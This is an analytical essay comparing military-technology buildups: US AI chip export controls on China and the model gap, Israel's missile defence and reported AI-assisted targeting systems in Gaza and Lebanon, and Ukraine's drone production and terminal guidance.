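President Trump changed direction in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions set by a January 2026 rule. China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers, independent laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

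Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had defended sales of a weaker chip by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Officials in Washington have defended both withholding chips and selling them as ways to keep China behind.

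In July Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each by then.

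On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 H200s, so most of the 600,000 were probably not yet in its sales figures. BIS had not been holding up sales, and Kessler had pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

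### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. After the 2023 rule, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, far out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but did not clearly cover computing power that a foreign data centre sold to that entity as a service.

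BIS closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, more than 2,000 times the threshold. The rule also requires licences for sales to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, except to American companies, and gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence.

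The government was divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that selling computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill in Congress that would give it authority over such sales. BIS now maintains that the practice has been illegal since 2023.

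The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year. Nvidia expects no effect because it expects other customers to buy the chips. If Jefferies is roughly right, the trade through foreign data centres was several times larger than Nvidia's licensed sales to China, which ran at about $10 billion a year.

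Some chips also reach China illegally, though nobody knows how many. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, but the developers could have used the chips in foreign data centres, so the patterns alone do not prove smuggling.

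American investigators are investigating a woman linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, over possible smuggling and help for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of his relationship with her (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*), and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. He disputes that she is a Chinese agent, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling was happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia had followed the rules, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

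### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the gap at eight months after testing DeepSeek V4, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. In September Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of 4.4 months by the Firefox maker Mozilla. Mozilla compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, reported in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), found the best Chinese model 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark.

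These results differ partly because some tests are easier to prepare for. V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, including some that are not public.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, public questions | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science, public questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
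| Moving software to another programming language, not public | 78% | 44% |

On the first test, the gap could not exceed 3 points because no model can score above 100%. CAISI's combined score, which adjusts for how hard each task is, implies that GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, but its method is open enough for others to check.

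The gap has probably widened since then. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, based partly on reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed new models because it could rent fewer chips. The recent evidence best fits a gap of six to nine months, which is more than many American officials assume when they warn that China is about to catch up.

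### Why a large gap in chips makes a small gap in models

The gap in computing power is much larger. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had been falling.

Chip ownership overstates the gap in computing power between the best American and Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies also rent chips, and most AI chips are used for other work, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier Labs Don't Use Most AI Compute*. An American chip used to recommend videos, for example, does not add to the American lead in models.

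Even a real gap in computing power translates into a fairly short delay, because the follower's power grows too. Suppose an American laboratory has five times the computing power of a Chinese one. Suppose also that both quadruple their power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, and that better methods cut the computing needed for any given result to a third each year. Each laboratory's effective power then grows 4 × 3 = 12 times a year, and the delay is

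delay in years = log(ratio of computing power) / log(yearly growth) = log 5 / log 12 ≈ 0.65

which is about eight months. If the American laboratory had ten times the power, the delay would be 11 months, so doubling the gap adds only about three months. Controls have more effect if they stop the follower's growth. If the Chinese laboratory could add no more chips and had to rely on better methods alone, it would need log 5 / log 3 ≈ 1.5 years to reach the level that the American one has today, and by then the American one would be further ahead. This is why limits on renting could matter more than limits on sales.

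Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, shortens the delay further by giving the copier much of the benefit of the first developer's work at a small fraction of the cost. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and maliciously. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. American companies have responded by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious customers. Distillation is a poor way to take the lead because it requires a stronger model to copy.

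Epoch AI found a gap in every period since 2023, but it is hard to tell how much of it the controls have caused. Chips are not the only difference between American and Chinese laboratories. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. She still considers advanced chips and memory China's main constraint. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who has little reason to flatter American policy, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

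### Which gap matters to armed forces

Neither gap matters much yet for most weapons. A small drone carries a cheap chip and a simple program, and China makes plenty of both. Targeting software needs more computing power, but far less than Chinese companies already own. A military can also lose the benefit of an eight-month lead by adopting the technology slowly.

Cyber operations are an exception, because armed forces can use a new model for them almost immediately. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier. That lag is long enough to find and use many security flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also found Kimi K3 well below the newest American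 models.

Computing power will matter more if armed forces start to run very large numbers of AI copies. Suppose one country can run a million copies of a good model and another only 50,000. They are equal at sorting intelligence if that takes each army 10,000 copies, but the first has a 20-fold advantage if both want to search every program on the enemy's networks at once. Computing power also matters if AI can speed up AI research, since a lead might then compound.

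### China's responses

In 2022 critics predicted that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* summarised their argument that Chinese chips had been too weak to win customers from Nvidia, and that without customers their makers could not afford to improve them. The prediction has partly come true. Beijing now restricts H200 imports to favour domestic chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

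China's chips remain far behind America's. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin can do about 25 times as many calculations a second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model, and has about five times the memory speed. Cheap electricity lets China run many weaker chips together, but its factories would have to produce enormous numbers of them. Beijing refused Nvidia's H200s, which could have helped Chinese laboratories immediately. The refusal shows how much it will give up to escape dependence, as Waltz would expect.

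China has also withheld materials that American industry needs. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and fighter jets. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to sell products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would generally refuse permission for sales to foreign military users. The rule closely resembled the American one for chips. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the October measures for a year. When BIS closed the rental route in November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any.

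Chinese companies have meanwhile released strong models that other countries can use for free. Mozilla counted seven Chinese models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August 2026. Closed models earned 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, and the largest Chinese models need 64 or more specialised chips to run well. Even so, any government with a modest data centre can now get a model a few months behind the best, and chip controls cannot prevent that.

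### Defensive substitute or containment

The case for seeing the controls as defensive is that they limit a rival's army without threatening its territory. In Jervis's terms they resemble a fort, since they can't be used to invade China. They can also be reversed in a day, unlike a missile programme. If they delay the PLA's use of AI by even a year, the United States and its allies may need fewer weapons to deter an attack on Taiwan.

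The word "substitute" does not describe the controls well. The United States has tightened them while building up its own military AI, and no official has offered to cut one in return for the other. Sullivan presented the controls both as a precaution and as a way to wear down an adversary's forces. The stated aim, a lead "as large as possible," matters most to a planner in Beijing. A state that wanted only to keep AI out of Chinese weapons could say what would satisfy it, but this aim sets no point at which the lead would be large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

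Supporters of the controls can reply that the same chips serve civilian and military uses, so no narrower rule would work. They can also point out that Beijing refused H200 chips after Washington relaxed its controls on them, which suggests that milder controls would not have calmed China either. But the offer was a weak test of that, because it came with a tariff, a quota and talk of getting China addicted to American technology, and it left the ban on newer chips in place.

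The controls seem more likely to have deepened Chinese suspicion than to have brought an attack on Taiwan closer. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan, which had at most about two years of reserves, attacked within months. China faces no such deadline, because older chips do not run out like fuel. The controls do remove one reason for China to spare Taiwan's chip factories, since it can no longer buy their best products, but seizing the factories would gain it little because they would soon stop running without Dutch machines and American parts.

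Domestic interests have also played a different role here than in Snyder's account. The company that profits most from AI chips lobbied to loosen the controls, so officials' fear of China and their belief that a few technologies would decide the future explain the widening of 2022 better than domestic interests do.

### The five answers

1. **The threat.** China's military does want American chips, and it plans to use AI in a war with the United States. Officials also cited China's wish to overtake American technology, which is partly ordinary economic rivalry.
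2. **The growth of aims.** The aim grew from denying chips to military users to keeping the largest possible lead over a whole country. Fear and a belief in the importance of a few technologies drove it. The sales of 2026 were a partial and brief retreat.
3. **The lead.** Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the leading AI computing power, and their best models are roughly six to nine months behind.
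4. **The rivals' response.** China has rented, smuggled and copied, and is building its own chips at great cost. It has also used its control of rare earths to push back. The broad controls are only four years old, and they have slowed China without stopping it.
5. **Control over others.** China has not changed its government, territory or policies to satisfy the controls, and Washington has not used force to impose them, so they are not imperial by the definition used here. They do give American officials a say over what companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Malaysia may sell.

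## Israel: from missile defence to AI-assisted targeting

Rockets from Gaza or southern Lebanon can reach Israeli towns within about a minute, which gives Israel a strong reason to invest in warning and interception. Its best-known defences can stop an attack without seizing territory. By 2023 its military was also using AI to help choose targets in Gaza, and by 2026 it was doing so in Lebanon and Iran.

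### Iron Dome

Israel began developing the Iron Dome missile defence system in 2007 and deployed the first units in 2011, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. It was built in response to short-range rockets from Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that seized power in Gaza in 2007, and Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. A radar tracks each rocket while a computer predicts where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the crew can let it fall. Otherwise they launch an interceptor, which explodes close to the rocket and costs roughly $40,000 to $50,000.

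The prediction saves a lot of money. Suppose an enemy fires 1,000 rockets, 300 of them are heading for towns, and the crews fire two interceptors at each of the 300. They use 600 interceptors, worth $30 million at the higher price. Firing two at every rocket would take 2,000 interceptors and cost $100 million.

Iron Dome resembles a fort in Jervis's terms, because its interceptors cannot occupy Gaza. But missile defence can make it easier to leave a conflict unresolved. The Israeli military's own inquiry into the Hamas attack of October 2023 found that Israel had followed a policy of "conflict management", which meant containing Hamas and keeping things as they were. Iron Dome probably made that policy easier to sustain by reducing the harm from rockets.

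### The barrier at Gaza

Hamas fighters entered Israel several times during the 2014 war, and tunnels became one of Israel's main worries. In December 2021 Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza that included an underground wall with sensors. The defence minister, Benny Gantz, said it would give citizens "a sense of security", DW reported. The barrier ran for 65 km and had a fence more than six metres high and hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, according to Ynetnews' *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*.

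On 7 October 2023 about 5,500 attackers entered Israel. Most came through 114 breaches in the fence and others by boat or paraglider, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to military findings reported by JNS. They killed more than 1,160 people and took about 250 hostages.

The underground wall seems to have worked, since Hamas planned an invasion that did not need tunnels. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that, according to the inquiry, commanders trusted the barrier so much that they stationed fewer troops behind it. The worst case they had considered was about 70 attackers crossing at two places. A fence only delays attackers until soldiers arrive, so improving the fence while reducing the number of soldiers can leave a border weaker than before.

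The inquiry called the surprise total, yet it identified at least ten warning signs in the two years before the attack. The military had a dossier, known as "Jericho Wall", describing a possible Hamas invasion, but its chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of it two weeks into the war. On the night before the attack, Israel detected dozens of Israeli SIM cards being activated in Gaza. The sensors had collected useful information, but people misread it. The Center for Israel Education lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the findings.

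The military was investigating itself, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had blocked an independent commission. Still, the findings embarrass the military, so it had little reason to invent them. The findings could have justified putting more soldiers on the border and questioning intelligence more. The government went much further and set out to destroy Hamas.

### How the Gospel and Lavender work

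Israel had started building its AI targeting tools before the attack. In 2019 the military created a division to produce targets with the help of AI, and in 2021 it used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in a war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later said in an interview quoted in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* that the military had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day. That would be 730 times the old rate, but *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that Kochavi was counting proposed targets, not air strikes.

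The Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to examine. Intelligence officers told +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that the system's suggestions included the homes of suspected Hamas members.

Lavender is about people. In April 2024, +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation of it that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, summarises their account, which has roughly these steps:

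1. **Training.** The software learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. The data also included some civil defence workers.
2. **Scoring.** It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many of these characteristics they shared.
3. **Marking.** People with high scores became potential targets.
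4. **Review.** An officer checked the person, often for only a few seconds.
5. **Locating.** Other software told the military when the person had come home. The Conversation gives the name of one such system as "Where's Daddy?".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of this. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence.

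| Reported figure | Who reported it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked by Lavender | Officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call | It is not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| About one in ten of those marks wrong | The same officers, describing an internal check | The tools reduce errors; the IDF gives no rate |
| About 20 seconds of review, mostly to confirm that the target was male | One of the officers | An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised officer must approve the target |
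| 15 to 20 civilian deaths allowed in a strike on a junior member | Two of the officers | Commanders must assess the expected harm of each strike separately |
| 100 Gospel targets a day in 2021 | Kochavi, speaking publicly | The Gospel only suggests objects, and analysts identify the targets |

If the officers were right that one in ten marks was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name it would take about 6,200 hours, or 26 days for 30 analysts working eight hours a day. Slower review was therefore feasible, at least for names on a list, and the reported haste looks like a choice about priorities.

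The error rate would also depend on how high a score the military required, because a lower threshold adds people on weaker evidence. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist who studies such systems, told the Los Angeles Times that relatives and people who work in propaganda or finance can have communication patterns like those of fighters. Human Rights Watch found Israeli military publications that treated frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of membership, although it could not establish exactly what data Lavender used. People fleeing bombs change both, so a system that relied on these signs would probably make more mistakes as the war went on.

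### How far to trust the accounts

The officers described what people did, while the IDF mostly described what its rules require, so both accounts could be partly right. But they conflict in places. One of +972's sources said that a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5" authorised attacks on every target where the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. The IDF says its procedures do not allow strikes by category.

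The documentary *NAZA*, whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, added testimony from 24 soldiers and intelligence insiders in September 2026. According to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), some described bombing suspected low-ranking members at home at night, knowing that the targets' families would die too. Yuval Abraham, one of the film's directors, had reported the Lavender story, so the film is only partly independent confirmation of it.

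The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses discuss different subjects, so their number proves less than it seems. It also objects that the filmmakers did not ask the IDF to respond. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* adds that armies estimate civilian deaths because the law requires it, and that most of the witnesses did not make final decisions about strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the witnesses included people involved in final authorisation.

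The testimony is good evidence that some officers approved targets after very little checking, but weaker evidence of how often this happened. Nobody outside the military has audited the error rate.

### What AI added to the bombing

According to +972, Israel struck far more targets a day in 2023 than in its earlier wars in Gaza.

| War | Length | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
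| 2008–09 | 22 days | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 days | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 days | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 days | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 days | 15,000 | 429 |

The daily rate was two to four times that of the earlier wars, a much smaller increase than in the production of targets. Aircraft, bombs and orders also limit a campaign. But intelligence officers said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets with military value after ten days to three weeks. The Gospel probably helped remove that limit.

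The government also wanted more destruction. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Halevi said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi said the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

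Ben Daniel goes too far in arguing that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the military calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which an air force can find without AI. Officials also relaxed the limits on civilian deaths, and the air force often used unguided bombs against junior members. AI had more to do with the strikes on homes, since finding tens of thousands of low-ranking suspects by hand would have taken much longer. Ben Daniel is more persuasive when he says that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions.

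By July 2025, UN satellite analysts had found about 193,000 buildings damaged or destroyed, 78% of all structures in Gaza. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas government, had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. In January 2026, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of about 70,000.

The United States paid for a large part of Israel's war effort. In a study for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, Hartung (2025) counted $21.7 billion in military aid from October 2023 to September 2025. That was about $11 billion a year, nearly three times the average under the agreement then in force, though the total included $4.4 billion to refill American stocks. Missile defence accounted for $6.2 billion. The aid bought aircraft, bombs and interceptors, and without them Israel would have had little use for a longer list of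 targets.

### Lebanon and Iran

Israel's campaign against Hezbollah depended heavily on older intelligence methods. In September 2024, Israel detonated explosives hidden in Hezbollah members' pagers, an act of sabotage that needed no AI. Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) that Israel had been able to read Lebanese phone and vehicle records for two decades, and that Hezbollah's part in Syria's civil war had damaged its security. AI then made sorting this intelligence much faster. An Israeli colonel said in 2023 that a system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

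In February 2026, 15 months into a ceasefire, an Israeli strike killed Ahmad Turmus, 62, a liaison between Hezbollah and a village near the Israeli border. His family said he was a former fighter who now did administrative work, including coordinating repairs. Israel said he had been handling military and financial matters to restore Hezbollah's infrastructure. It is unclear what led the military to choose him, so the case is better evidence of how much data Israel can gather on one person than of what AI decided.

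Later that month Israel and the United States attacked Iran, and Israel killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with the help of images from Tehran's street cameras. Hezbollah then struck Israel, and the war in Lebanon resumed. Al Jazeera's *أسرار "السحابة العسكرية" التي تقود عدوان إسرائيل على لبنان وإيران*, an Arabic report citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, describes a central military network that supported the attacks on Iran and Lebanon. The network plans strikes, transcribes radio traffic, and gathers live data on interceptions and incoming missiles and drones. A rival therefore cannot tell from the network's existence whether Israel intends to defend itself or attack.

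Some claims about Israel's use of AI to pick targets in Iran rest on little evidence. In Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), the analyst Trita Parsi suggested that AI had chosen a Tehran park because it was called "Police Park". A human planner working from a list of names could have made the same mistake.

### Whether Israel dominates the region

Israel can find and kill its enemies' leaders, which few states can do to their rivals. But Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran have all attacked it since October 2023, so it has not achieved lasting dominance. Hamas and Hezbollah kept firing rockets after Iron Dome entered service 15 years ago.

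Armed groups have also adapted. Hezbollah has returned to guerrilla warfare, with smaller units that need fewer orders and safer, less convenient ways of communicating. This makes its members harder to track, though it probably also makes large attacks harder to organise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) notes that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge, so Iran does not have to work out every response alone.

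Israel also needs enough interceptors and bombs. Nimra Javed argues in *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that armies that find targets faster will need larger stocks of weapons. The war with Iran depleted American stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the US Navy then asked for a 1,200% increase in production, although Javed found no evidence that AI had caused the higher demand. The war also used up many American Patriot interceptors, so the United States may have fewer to spare for allies. According to JNS, a proposed American budget for 2026 cut joint spending on Iron Dome from $110 million to $60 million and put $100 million into Arrow 3, which stops ballistic missiles in space. The change probably reflects a shift in the main threat from short-range rockets to missiles from Iran and Yemen.

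Before the war, American aid covered about 20% of Israel's defence budget, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The current American pledge of $38 billion over ten years runs out in 2028. In 2025 the Senate rejected two attempts to block arms sales, with 15 votes in favour each time. But by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026), some members of Congress had promised to stop supporting even joint missile defence because of alleged Israeli violations of international law. Cutting that money first would weaken the most defensive part of Israel's forces, and with fewer interceptors Israel would have more reason to strike launchers early.

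### Prevention as defence

Israel describes its operations in Gaza as self-defence. It said it killed Turmus because he was helping an enemy rebuild, and did not claim that he was about to attack. The inquiry into 7 October helps explain this preventive reasoning. It found that analysts had focused on Hamas's intentions and paid too little attention to its capabilities. It also found that Hamas had coordinated with Hezbollah and Iran on a war plan to destroy Israel. A government that has misread its enemy's intentions so badly may decide to attack any dangerous capability it can find. Like Austria in Jervis's comparison, Israel has little time to correct a mistake.

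Whether preventive strikes make a state safer depends on how its enemies react. Suppose a group has a 10% chance each year of launching an attack that would kill 1,000 people, or an expected 100 deaths a year. If strikes halve the number of people an attack would kill but double the chance of one, the expected number is still 100 (20% of 500), and the strikes have also killed people. Strikes work better if they cripple the group for years, as Israel hoped to do to Hamas, and worse if the survivors can easily recruit people who have lost relatives.

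### Control over neighbours

Many critics think the strikes and restricted zones have become a way of controlling Palestinians. In October 2023 the IDF told 1.1 million residents of northern Gaza to leave their homes, and by late November the fighting had displaced about 1.7 million people. The IDF said the order protected civilians, but many Palestinians saw it as the start of permanent expulsion. Witnesses in *NAZA* describe soldiers razing whole neighbourhoods and killing Palestinians in "no-go zones". Israel and Egypt had already restricted the movement of people and goods into and out of Gaza for years.

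The power targets are stronger evidence of an attempt to control politics. Intelligence officers told +972 that the military bombed high-rises partly so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas. The military said all these attacks had legitimate military targets.

Israel can answer that Hamas fights from among civilians, so any effort to stop it will disrupt their lives. That may justify some restrictions, but taking control of territory is imperial by the definition used here, even if the aim is to stop attacks. The evidence is weaker in Lebanon, where Israel's strikes influenced who could rebuild a border village, and weaker still in Iran, whose government survived the killing of its leader.

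South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. The court opened proceedings on 11 January 2024, according to Suchman, but this does not establish that the accusation is true. According to +972, a 2015 UN report described Israel's bombing of family homes in the 2014 war as a potential war crime and "a new pattern" of attack. The later UN satellite analysis measured the damage in Gaza but did not assess whether each strike was lawful.

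### The five answers

1. **The threat.** It was real and severe. Hamas killed more than 1,160 people in a day, and Israel also faced rockets from Hezbollah and missiles from Iran.
2. **The growth of aims.** Israel moved from intercepting rockets and containing Hamas to destroying it, and to killing leaders in Lebanon and Iran. The shock of 7 October was the main cause. The targeting tools, which Israel had already built, made the larger aims easier to pursue.
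3. **The lead.** Israel is far ahead of its neighbours in intelligence and air power. AI widened that lead by speeding up the choice of targets, but American weapons and decades of spying contributed more.
4. **The rivals' response.** Hamas got past the barrier less than two years after Israel finished it, Hezbollah broke up its units, and Iran and Hezbollah both fought back in 2026. Israel does not have lasting dominance.
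5. **Control over others.** Israel used its forces to displace most of Gaza's people and decide where they could live. That makes the buildup imperial there by the definition used here, although ground troops and the blockade did much of the controlling.

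## Ukraine and Russia: drones and AI in a war of survival

Russia already occupied Ukrainian land when Ukraine began its drone buildup. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, launched a full invasion in February 2022 and still held about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2026. By 2023 Ukraine was short of artillery shells, and its soldiers turned to cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera. In interviews for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian officers and manufacturers said they wanted machines to replace soldiers in direct combat because Russia has far more soldiers.

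### Output, makers and casualties

| Year | Drones made in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million (independent estimates) or 7 million (government plan) |

The figures up to 2025 and the plan for 2026 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, and the Kyiv Post reported the independent estimates. Ukrainian officials have also given much higher numbers. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). He may have meant factory capacity. According to Janes, he said in June 2025 that Ukraine could build about eight million a year but lacked the money. It built about half that number.

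Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as a year earlier. Total output probably grew less, since the same increase would mean Ukraine was making nearly 15 million drones a year, more than even Zelensky said. The agency has probably taken over purchases that army units and charities used to make themselves.

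More than 160 companies make FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine Will Produce Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and Seven Million Drones*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, put the number of companies sharing the government's weapons money at about 1,300. This spreads the money thinly, and the companies are short of workers, but scattered workshops are harder for Russian missiles to destroy. Money from allies has become less of a constraint. Powers found that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available for 2026 was still unspent in October.

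The council attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones. Scroll.media's *Ukraine Can Produce 10 Million Drones Per Year* quotes a deputy defence minister as saying that drones of all kinds carry out 80% of strikes. Both figures come from a government that wants money for drones, and casualties from drones are more reliably caught on camera than those from shells. Even so, drones have clearly changed the fighting. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) said that Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people and now often have only a few. Russia gained about 400 square kilometres a month in 2025 but only about 10 a month from May 2026, according to an AFP analysis in HotNews.ro's *Șeful armatei ucrainene, despre situația pe front*. Drones are probably the main reason for the slowdown, although Russia has also been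 losing soldiers faster than it recruits them.

### The last few hundred metres

Jamming affects an FPV drone most just before it hits. As the drone flies away from the pilot, his radio signal weakens, while the signal from a jammer near the target grows stronger. If both transmit with equal power and the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 200 m from the jammer, the jammer's signal is (10,000/200)², or 2,500, times stronger, because signal strength falls with the square of the distance. Hills and trees can also cut the link as the drone descends.

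Ukrainian companies solved much of this problem with a small computer that takes over at the end:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on his screen.
2. He marks the target, and the computer stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. The computer finds the same shape in each new picture and steers to keep it in the centre.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on towards the target.

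The pilot still chooses the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes it as a fail-safe for when interference breaks the link.

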